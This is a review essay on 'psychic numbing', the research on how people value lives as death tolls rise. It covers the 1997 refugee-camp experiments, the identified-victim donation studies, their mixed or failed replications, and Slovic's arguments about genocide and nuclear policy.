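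Dyer and Kolic looked for the curve outside the laboratory, in about 19 million tweets about Covid-19 that users in 12 countries posted between March and June 2020. Mentions of death rose with the national death rate but much less than proportionally, with exponents from 0.085 to 0.36, while emotional words became rarer. That fits numbing, but people may also have been getting used to the pandemic. How often people mention death is also a poor measure of how much they value saving a life.

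### "A life is a life"

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues believed that, in most circumstances, "a life is a life," so saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100, regardless of how many others remain in danger or whether the rescue comes early or late. They therefore did not think people should value lives along this curve. They offered little argument for their belief, but it gave them a definite standard to compare with people's judgments.

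Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also distinguished their effect, psychophysical numbing, from the psychic numbing that Robert Jay Lifton described in his 1967 book on Hiroshima survivors, who said they very quickly "ceased to feel." In a footnote, they called Lifton's kind emotional and adaptive, because it helps survivors and rescue workers cope with trauma. Psychophysical numbing is more a matter of thinking or perception, and may leave people less able to appreciate the consequences of their actions. An official comparing two grant applications doesn't need to feel less in order to keep working, as a nurse in an overwhelmed hospital may.

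Later writers have often blurred the distinction between psychic numbing and psychophysical numbing. Dyer and Kolic credit Lifton with the term "psychophysical numbing," and Slovic himself now describes the 1997 experiments as a demonstration of psychic numbing.

### Saving 4,500 refugees

By the summer of 1994, more than a million people had fled the war in Rwanda, and cholera was spreading in the refugee camps in neighboring Zaire. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 undergraduates in an economics statistics course to imagine being officials of a small developing country and to compare four programs that cost about the same. One would repair roads and another would create jobs. The other two would each provide enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

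The students compared the programs in pairs, but never the two refugee programs with each other. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers meant a preference for the refugee program over the domestic one, the small-camp program averaged 0.45 and the large-camp program −0.20. The gap was small for a 13-point scale but statistically significant (p < .01).

Almost all the students then agreed that both refugee programs would save the same number of lives. When asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44 percent still chose the smaller camp, 42 percent saw no difference and 14 percent chose the larger one. Even the 22 students who saw no difference had earlier rated the small-camp program higher (0.93 versus 0.41), although with so few people the gap was not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

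There could be good reasons to prefer the small camp. A little clean water in a huge, desperate camp might start a riot, or the people it saved might catch cholera again because disease spreads more easily there. Only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, but several of them cited it as a reason to help the larger camp.

A more serious problem is that the result did not replicate. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the experiment three times with online participants in the United States and Britain, and each time people favored the large camp. In the original, camp size accounted for 14 percent of the variation in ratings that other factors in the design did not explain (partial eta squared). In the replications it accounted for 6, 21 and 13 percent, all in the opposite direction. Ziano and colleagues called this "sensitization" and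 suggested that it might involve people's knowledge, their ideology, the way they compared the programs or a wish to put their own country first. A camp of 250,000 may also have looked like the graver emergency when compared with a road program.

### The water plane

In the second experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues paid 162 University of Oregon students $4 each to judge whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to Zaire. Each plane could keep about 1,500 disease victims alive a day. In a camp of 11,000, it would raise the share of victims' water needs met by aid from 5 to 50 percent, or from 50 to 95 percent. In a camp of 250,000, the increase would be from 5 to 7 percent, or from 93 to 95 percent. The plane's equipment was either certain to work or had a 60 percent chance of working. Every student judged all eight combinations, one per page.

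On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They decided to send the plane to the small camps 93 percent of the time and to the large camps 59 percent.

The plane's reliability affected ratings far less than the size of the camp did. A plane that is certain to work saves 1,500 people a day, while one with a 60 percent chance of working saves 900 on average. That difference raised the benefit rating by only 0.34 points, compared with 1.92 points for a difference in camp size that had no effect on the number saved.

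The risk of riots and contagion doesn't explain this pattern well. Both dangers should be greatest in a large camp where most people still lack clean water, so students should have lowered their rating of the plane most there. But they lowered it about as much in the large camp where 93 percent of the need was already met.

The 1997 paper presents the ratings as support for the psychophysical curve, but they fit it only partly. As the curve predicts, students rated late aid higher than early aid, by 5.73 to 5.27, but the difference in their decisions to send the plane (77 against 75 percent) was not significant. The plane would meet 2 percent of the need in the large camp, which implies about 75,000 victims there. With an exponent of 0.5, saving 1,500 of them with late aid should count about four times as much as saving 1,500 with early aid, and nearly as much as early aid to the small camp.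 Instead, the ratings depended mainly on whether the plane covered 45 percent of the need, as in the small camp, or 2 percent. People seem to have judged the plane more by the share of the problem it would solve than by how many deaths would remain.

The questionnaire may have encouraged this. The 1,500 lives appeared in the introduction, while each scenario gave percentages. Students also rated the benefit of sending the plane "to this camp," and a small camp gains more in proportion to its size. The decision to send the plane is harder to attribute to the wording, although students were instructed to base it on the benefit they had just marked.

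Only 60 percent of the students realized that the plane would save about the same number of people in either camp. The team dropped the 17 percent who thought it would save more in the small camp, since those students had a sound reason to prefer that camp. The team kept the 23 percent who thought it would save more in the large camp, which should have made numbing harder to find.

Ziano and colleagues repeated this experiment twice and found numbing both times. Camp size accounted for 62 and 24 percent of the variation, on the same measure as before, compared with 55 percent in the original. Their five rounds of data collection, including those that reversed the first experiment, had 4,799 participants in total. FORRT's page on *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication attempt and records the outcome as "mixed."

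### How many lives are worth $10 million?

The third experiment reversed the question. Another 165 Oregon students imagined that they chaired a charitable foundation. Three medical institutions had each asked for $10 million for a new treatment, each for a different disease. The students wrote down the minimum number of lives each treatment would have to save in the next year to deserve the money. They later learned how many lives each treatment would save and ranked the three proposals.

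| Deaths last year | Median minimum, students whose estimates rose with the death toll (107) | Median minimum, students who gave one number throughout (47) | Lives saved, as stated for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 10,000 (67%) |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 100 | 15,000 (9%) |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 20,000 (7%) |

About 65 percent of the students asked for more lives to be saved when the disease killed more people. Slovic calculated from their median answers that the foundation would pay up to $1,111 per life for the rarest disease but only $100 for the most common. For the 28 percent who gave the same number each time, the same calculation gives $100,000 per life. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues concluded that the people least affected by the size of a problem also valued lives most. However, a quarter of this group answered one life or fewer, and some of them may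 have been refusing to put a price on lives.

The students had no information about how many lives $10 million usually saves, so they had only the death toll to guide their guesses. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues thought many had started with a reasonable percentage for the rarest disease, such as half, and lowered it slightly for the others. Someone might also expect more from a treatment for a common disease because it has more patients to cure. But a foundation that can spend its money on any disease has no reason to fund a treatment that saves 9,000 lives for $10 million and reject one that saves 90,000 for the same amount.

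Numbing was much less common when the students ranked the proposals side by side. Of the 164 who did so, 60 percent ranked them by lives saved. Only 16 percent ranked them by the proportion saved, the order predicted by a curve with an exponent of 0.5, which puts the rarest disease far ahead. The remaining group was 39 students, or 24 percent, according to the manuscript's table. Its text gives 34 percent, which would bring the total to 110 percent.

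The students now saw the proposals side by side, and they read how many lives each treatment would save instead of having to come up with a number themselves. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes, but it shows that many of the students who had required a treatment for the larger disease to save more lives would fund it once they could see that it saved the most.

### Why a share can outweigh a number

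Psychologists now often call this pattern proportion dominance. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, attribute it to how easily people can evaluate each figure. Without a comparison, people struggle to tell whether 1,500 lives is a lot or a little, but saving 45 percent of a camp sounds like a success and saving 2 percent sounds futile. The proportion therefore evokes more feeling. When people see several rescues together, the number of lives saved also becomes easier to evaluate, which would explain why the students ranked the treatments differently from how they had judged them one at a time.

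In *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (1997), Baron suggested that people generally confuse proportions with differences, as children and the news media also do. He reported that people would pay less for government medical insurance when a disease had more patients who could not be cured, even though the number who could be cured was the same. In a second experiment, people decided how much of an imaginary government windfall to spend on reducing various risks. They gave similar answers whether they read percentages or numbers of lives, although they knew some of the risks were more common than others. Baron's explanation does not depend on emotion. If it is right, people are making a mistake about quantities and may not value lives in large tragedies any less.

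James Friedrich, one of the original team, published a further study of numbing with other colleagues in 1999. Dyer and Kolic count it among the studies supporting a psychophysical account of how people evaluate deaths. That account describes diminishing sensitivity but does not explain where it comes from. Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed an explanation in 2009. Olivola wrote in the British Academy Review (2010) that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember, and that its perceived size is its rank among them.

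Suppose someone remembers ten events, with death tolls of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 150 and 3,000. A toll of 10 exceeds seven of them and a toll of 20 equals or exceeds eight, so the ten extra deaths make a difference. Tolls of 1,000 and 1,010 both exceed nine, so the ten extra deaths make no difference. Sensitivity falls as tolls rise because small events are much more common than large ones.

*Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016) describes how Olivola and Sagara checked this. They counted deaths in natural and industrial disasters from 2003 to 2007, searched news headlines for phrases such as "10 people died," and asked participants to recall deadly events. Small tolls greatly outnumbered large ones in all three sources. News coverage overrepresented the largest disasters, but not enough to change this pattern.

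The theory also predicts that people's sensitivity will depend on the death tolls they have seen. Olivola and Sagara found that changing the range of tolls people considered altered how they perceived death tolls. They also surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. Sensitivity fell off more steeply in Japan and the United States, where disasters with very many deaths are less common. The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey, because the four countries differ in many other ways.

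Their theory explains how people perceive death tolls better than it explains how they value rescues. Tolls of 11,000 and 250,000 both exceed nearly every toll most people remember, so saving 1,500 people would hardly change the rank of either. If people judged by rank alone, they would see little difference between rescues in the two camps, but the students in the water-plane experiment saw a large one.

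## Slovic on feeling, numbers and mass death, 2007 to the present

A decade after the 1997 experiments on hypothetical rescues, Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, asked why people who go to great lengths to save one person in distress have repeatedly ignored genocide. The title comes from a remark by Mother Teresa, which continues, "If I look at the one, I will." When he wrote the paper, militias backed by the Sudanese government were killing civilians in Darfur. In Rwanda in 1994, about 800,000 people were murdered in 100 days, and the United Nations cut its peacekeeping force there from 2,500 to 270.

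### From feeling to inaction

Slovic's argument starts with affect, the quick feeling that something is good or bad. He wrote that without affect, information has little meaning and people don't use it in their decisions. Affect depends on attention and mental images. People can easily pay attention to and picture a child with a name and a face, but not a death toll, so they can read that 200,000 people have died without feeling strongly enough to act. Most people would agree on reflection that 200,000 deaths are far worse than one, but Slovic thought that this slower, analytic judgment often fails to correct the first, intuitive response.

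Slovic cited an experiment in which students rated their support for buying new airport safety equipment. Each student read only one description of the benefit. Those who read that the equipment would save 98 percent of 150 lives at risk supported it more than those who read that it would save 150 lives. Saving 85 percent of the 150, or about 128 people, also drew more support than saving 150. As in the water-plane experiment, the proportion of lives saved affected support more than the number did.

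Slovic then compared four curves relating the number of lives saved to the value of saving them. Two are standards for how people should value lives:

- On a straight line, every life has equal value, so saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one.
- On a line that bends upward, further deaths matter more once losses are so large that they threaten the survival of a whole people.

The other two describe how people may actually value lives:

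- On a flattening curve, each additional life adds less than the one before. This is the psychophysical curve from the 1997 experiments.
- On a collapsing curve, feeling is strongest for one life, starts to decline at two, and collapses at some larger number.

On a flattening curve, value never falls. With an exponent of 0.5, saving 800,000 people would still be worth about 900 times as much as saving one. Slovic recognized that a flattening curve could not fully explain apathy toward genocide, because it implies a strong response to the first deaths that continues as the toll rises. He therefore bases his explanation on the collapsing curve.

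In 2004, the psychologists Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich distinguished valuation by feeling, which depends on whether there is something to save but hardly on how much, from valuation by calculation, which depends more steadily on quantity. They asked people how much they would donate to save one panda or four. People offered more for four when dots represented the pandas, but the number made little difference when cute pictures represented them. This complicates using vivid images to overcome numbness, because an image that makes people care may also make them overlook how many others need help.

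### One child against statistics, eight children or two

The best-known experiments behind the collapse compare one named child with statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Another gave statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children.

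In a study of 159 people, those who read only about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, and those who read only the statistics gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43. Slovic found the third group's result especially discouraging because it means that information about the scale of a famine can reduce help for someone caught in it.

In another study, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson cut gifts to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36 but left gifts to the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.17 without it and $1.26 with it. People therefore became more consistent by giving less to Rokia. Small and colleagues did not claim that the original gifts to her were too large, since they saw no correct amount to give. They considered only the inconsistency a bias.

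They also borrowed a technique from Hsee and Rottenstreich, asking 165 people either to solve arithmetic problems or describe their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading the letter. Those who described their feelings and then read about Rokia gave an average of $2.34. The other three groups, who had done arithmetic, read the statistics or both, gave averages between $1.19 and $1.54. The paper gives the same F statistic, 3.49, for the effect of the first task on gifts to Rokia (p < .01) and on gifts overall (p = .063), so at least one of these figures must be a misprint.

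The donations fit Slovic's account better than people's reported feelings do. In the 121-person study, Small and colleagues asked people how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and the average ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Feelings correlated more strongly with gifts among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39), but with only about 30 people per group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The two letters also differed in more than the number of victims. Rokia's letter had a photograph, a name and a promise that the money would go to her, while the other letter did not tie the gift to a specific person.

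Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, came closer to isolating the effect of the number of victims. Students at the Hebrew University read about either one sick child or eight who would die without a drug. The drug would cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in total, whether for one child or all eight. Some students also saw the children's ages, names and photographs. Kogut and Ritov cut the individual photographs from a group portrait, so the same children appeared in both versions.

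| Study | One child, identified | Eight children, identified | One child, unidentified | Eight children, unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 students, hypothetical gifts | 83.90 | 43.48 | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| 112 students, hypothetical gifts | 52.9 | 29.9 | 36.1 | 45.4 |
| 78 students, real gifts | 6.37 | 3.22 | not tested | not tested |

*Mean gifts in shekels. "Identified" means by age, name and photograph.*

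Photographs and names raised gifts to a single child but not to the group. When the children were unidentified, the number made no clear difference, though the group drew slightly more in the second study. This matters for Slovic's argument because most victims of a distant genocide are anonymous to the foreigners who hear about it. For anonymous victims, these results support the claim that compassion stops growing as the number rises, but not the claim that it falls.

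The feeling that declined was closer to distress than to compassion. Students in the real-money study rated how "worried, upset and sad" they felt at 5.66 out of 7 for the single child and 4.92 for the group. Their ratings of "sympathy and compassion" did not differ significantly, at 5.34 for the child and 5.54 for the group.

The preference for a single child also depends on judging each case separately. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that the preference reversed when people had to choose between one child and the other seven, with 69 percent choosing to help the seven. As in the 1997 ranking of medical treatments, people took numbers into account once they could compare the alternatives.

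Slovic also reported a then-unpublished experiment suggesting that the decline can begin with the second victim. Swedish students could donate their earnings from another experiment to Rokia, to a boy named Moussa, or to both children. They gave less to the pair and felt less positive about giving. Their feelings predicted donations to either child alone (r = 0.52) much better than donations to the pair (r = 0.19). Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, reported similar declines in giving and in both self-reported and physiological measures of feeling. But they also reversed the decline by describing the victims as a more unified group, so a larger number does not by itself weaken the response.

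None of these experiments measured how giving changes as the number of victims rises from one through hundreds to many thousands. They compared one child with two, with eight or with a list of statistics. Slovic extrapolated the rest of the collapsing curve from those comparisons and presented it as a possibility.

### Does the collapse replicate?

In 2024 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman published a preregistered replication of two of the experiments on Rokia and the statistics, using hypothetical donations. FORRT's page on *Sympathy and callousness* lists the replication as failed. Whether the victim was identifiable explained essentially none of the variation in giving. The partial eta squared was .000 (95 percent confidence interval .000 to .003), compared with .06 in the original study of 121 people.

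FORRT's page on *The "identified victim" effect* lists another failed replication, by Majumder and colleagues (2024). They repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 1,835 Americans recruited online and found no significant difference between donations for one child and for eight, whether or not the children were identified. As of August 2026, the atlas listed no other replications of either paper.

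Neither replication is conclusive. Both used hypothetical money, while the Rokia experiments and Kogut and Ritov's last study used cash. Majumder and colleagues also limited answers to between $0 and $5. Participants offered about $3 on average, and in one condition about 36 percent offered the maximum, so the scale could have hidden a difference in either direction.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have produced different findings partly because researchers used them to answer different questions. In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments to test whether identifying victims increases help, and found a very small correlation of 0.05. Maier and his colleagues later reanalyzed these data, found moderate evidence of publication bias, and estimated the correlation at 0.002 after adjusting for it.

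In *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), Butts, Lunt and colleagues pooled 95 samples with a total of 13,259 people and found that people intended to help less, and actually helped less, when there were more victims. This is the best evidence for a general decline in helping, but the samples averaged only about 140 people, and journals are more likely to publish small studies if they find an effect. A single preregistered study of 1,835 people that finds no effect should therefore carry considerable weight.

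Other types of decisions produce different patterns. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* (2015), Wiss, Andersson, Slovic and colleagues asked people to allocate vaccines. In two of their three experiments, identifying a single recipient had no effect or a negative one, while identifying a group had a more reliable positive effect. This is nearly the opposite of what Kogut and Ritov found.

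These results fit the claim that concern levels off as the number of victims grows much better than the claim that it collapses. Even where the replications found no preference for one child, people offered about the same amount to help eight children as to help one. Maier and his colleagues concluded that people may be insensitive to the number of victims rather than especially generous to one. Giving may still decline under some conditions, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that people care less as more people suffer.

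Slovic only partly distinguished between the two in his 2024 article, *Valuing life*. He wrote that caring declines "in some cases," but repeated the slogan "the more who die, the less we care." He also cited the 1997 result on saving 4,500 refugees, although Ziano and colleagues had found the opposite in all three of their replication attempts.

### Can people not feel, or do they avoid it?

Slovic attributed fading compassion to a limited capacity to feel. The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed in 2011 that people could feel more for a large group but suppress their feelings before these become strong, because they expect the group's needs to be overwhelming or costly. In one experiment, people felt less for a group than for an individual only if they expected to be asked for money. In another, only people skilled at regulating their emotions showed the decline. The decline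 also appeared when Cameron and Payne told people to hold back their emotions, but not when they told them to let themselves feel.

Helping may also seem pointless when many people are in need. The John Templeton Foundation's *The paradox of our collapsing compassion* describes how Lim and DeSteno eliminated the decline in compassion by convincing participants that their help would make a tangible difference, for example to victims of civil war in Darfur. Butts and colleagues found that people expected to have less impact and to feel less good about helping when there were more victims.

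These explanations imply different remedies. If people cannot feel for thousands, describing mass suffering more vividly will have only a limited effect. If they avoid feeling because help seems expensive or futile, an affordable way to help that visibly works could restore their concern.

### Moral argument, law and "profound incoherence"

Slovic thought affect was often useful. It helped early humans avoid immediate dangers and protect their families, and it still lets people make many decisions quickly and efficiently. But it did not evolve to deal with distant mass murder.

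Slovic nevertheless hoped to make use of feeling. He wanted journalists to cover genocide as vividly as they cover natural disasters. In 2004 the nightly news programs of the three main American networks spent a combined 26 minutes on the genocide in Darfur. He also suggested bringing people from Darfur into American communities to tell their stories.

A later case supports this hope. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (2020) reports that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold after newspapers published photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who drowned in September 2015. The donors could no longer help Alan, but his photograph moved them to help many people they had never seen.

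Slovic thought such feelings were unreliable because they fade and favor victims who are nearby or easy to imagine. He concluded that efforts to stop genocide must rely on moral argument and international law instead, and called for laws and institutions that would compel governments to act once they learn of one. He left the details to legal scholars and others.

A legal duty can compensate for weak feelings, but it needs governments willing to enforce it, as Slovic's account of the Genocide Convention illustrates. The United Nations adopted the treaty in 1948, but the United States took 40 years to ratify it, and then only in a weakened form. Senator William Proxmire gave 3,211 speeches in favor of ratification. While the Iraqi government was destroying the country's rural Kurdish population, the Reagan administration sided with Saddam Hussein for economic and political reasons.

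In 2024 Slovic called the way people value lives "profound incoherence," because a life that seems precious when it alone is in danger loses value when many others are in danger too. But the value of a life can depend on how many others are at risk without being incoherent. Slovic's own upward-bending standard works this way, making each life more valuable as a group nears extinction. His objection must therefore be that value changes in the wrong direction, which is a moral claim as well as a logical one.

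Stephan Dickert, Slovic and two colleagues discussed these standards in a 2015 article on public policy. They noted that theories in economics and psychology predict that value will flatten in this way, and thought this could lead to poor responses when many lives are at risk. But how people are asked to value something also affects the result. Kogut and Ritov, for example, found that preferences reversed between separate judgments and direct choices. That reversal is stronger evidence of incoherence than a flattening curve alone, because the preference changes while the children and their needs stay the same.

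### From small donations to government decisions

Slovic acknowledged that every genocide raises its own political, economic and military obstacles. He claimed only that psychology helps explain why politics so often outweighs morality. Even so, his experiments differ greatly from a government's decision, because a government may have to risk soldiers' lives, alliances and its standing with voters, while a student deciding whether to give away $2 risks only the money.

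Large death tolls also do not always prevent a response. Private donors gave more than $1 billion after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which Slovic attributed partly to intimate news coverage. If he is right, the weaker response to Darfur may have had as much to do with how little television coverage it received, 26 minutes, as with the number of dead. Many Americans may hardly have known about the killing. Donations may also be a poor guide to political support. Appeals about a single victim have generally increased donations, but studies of support for policies have generally found the opposite.

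Officials often knew that mass killings were happening. US military intelligence had satellite photographs of massacre sites two days after the killing in Rwanda began. To explain inaction in such cases, Slovic later combined numbing with what he called the prominence effect. When a decision involves conflicting goals, people often choose based on the goal that dominates their attention instead of weighing them all. Leaders may sincerely say that they must protect people from genocide, but then focus on security or political consequences because distant deaths evoke so little feeling. This account is closer to how governments decide than the donation experiments are. But a leader who knowingly put national interests first would make the same choice, so inaction alone cannot show that numbing was the cause.

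Slovic has since applied the idea to nuclear war. He cited Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that the expected death toll of the American war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. By Ellsberg's account, nobody had judged the extra deaths necessary, and they resulted from replacing atomic bombs with cheaper and far more powerful hydrogen bombs. Flattening alone could explain this, since planners who saw 200 million deaths as not much worse than 15 million would have had little reason to object. Slovic also quoted General Curtis LeMay, who directed the firebombing of Japanese cities and said that "killing Japanese didn't bother me very much." That is weaker evidence of numbing, because LeMay may have felt little about enemy deaths whatever their number.
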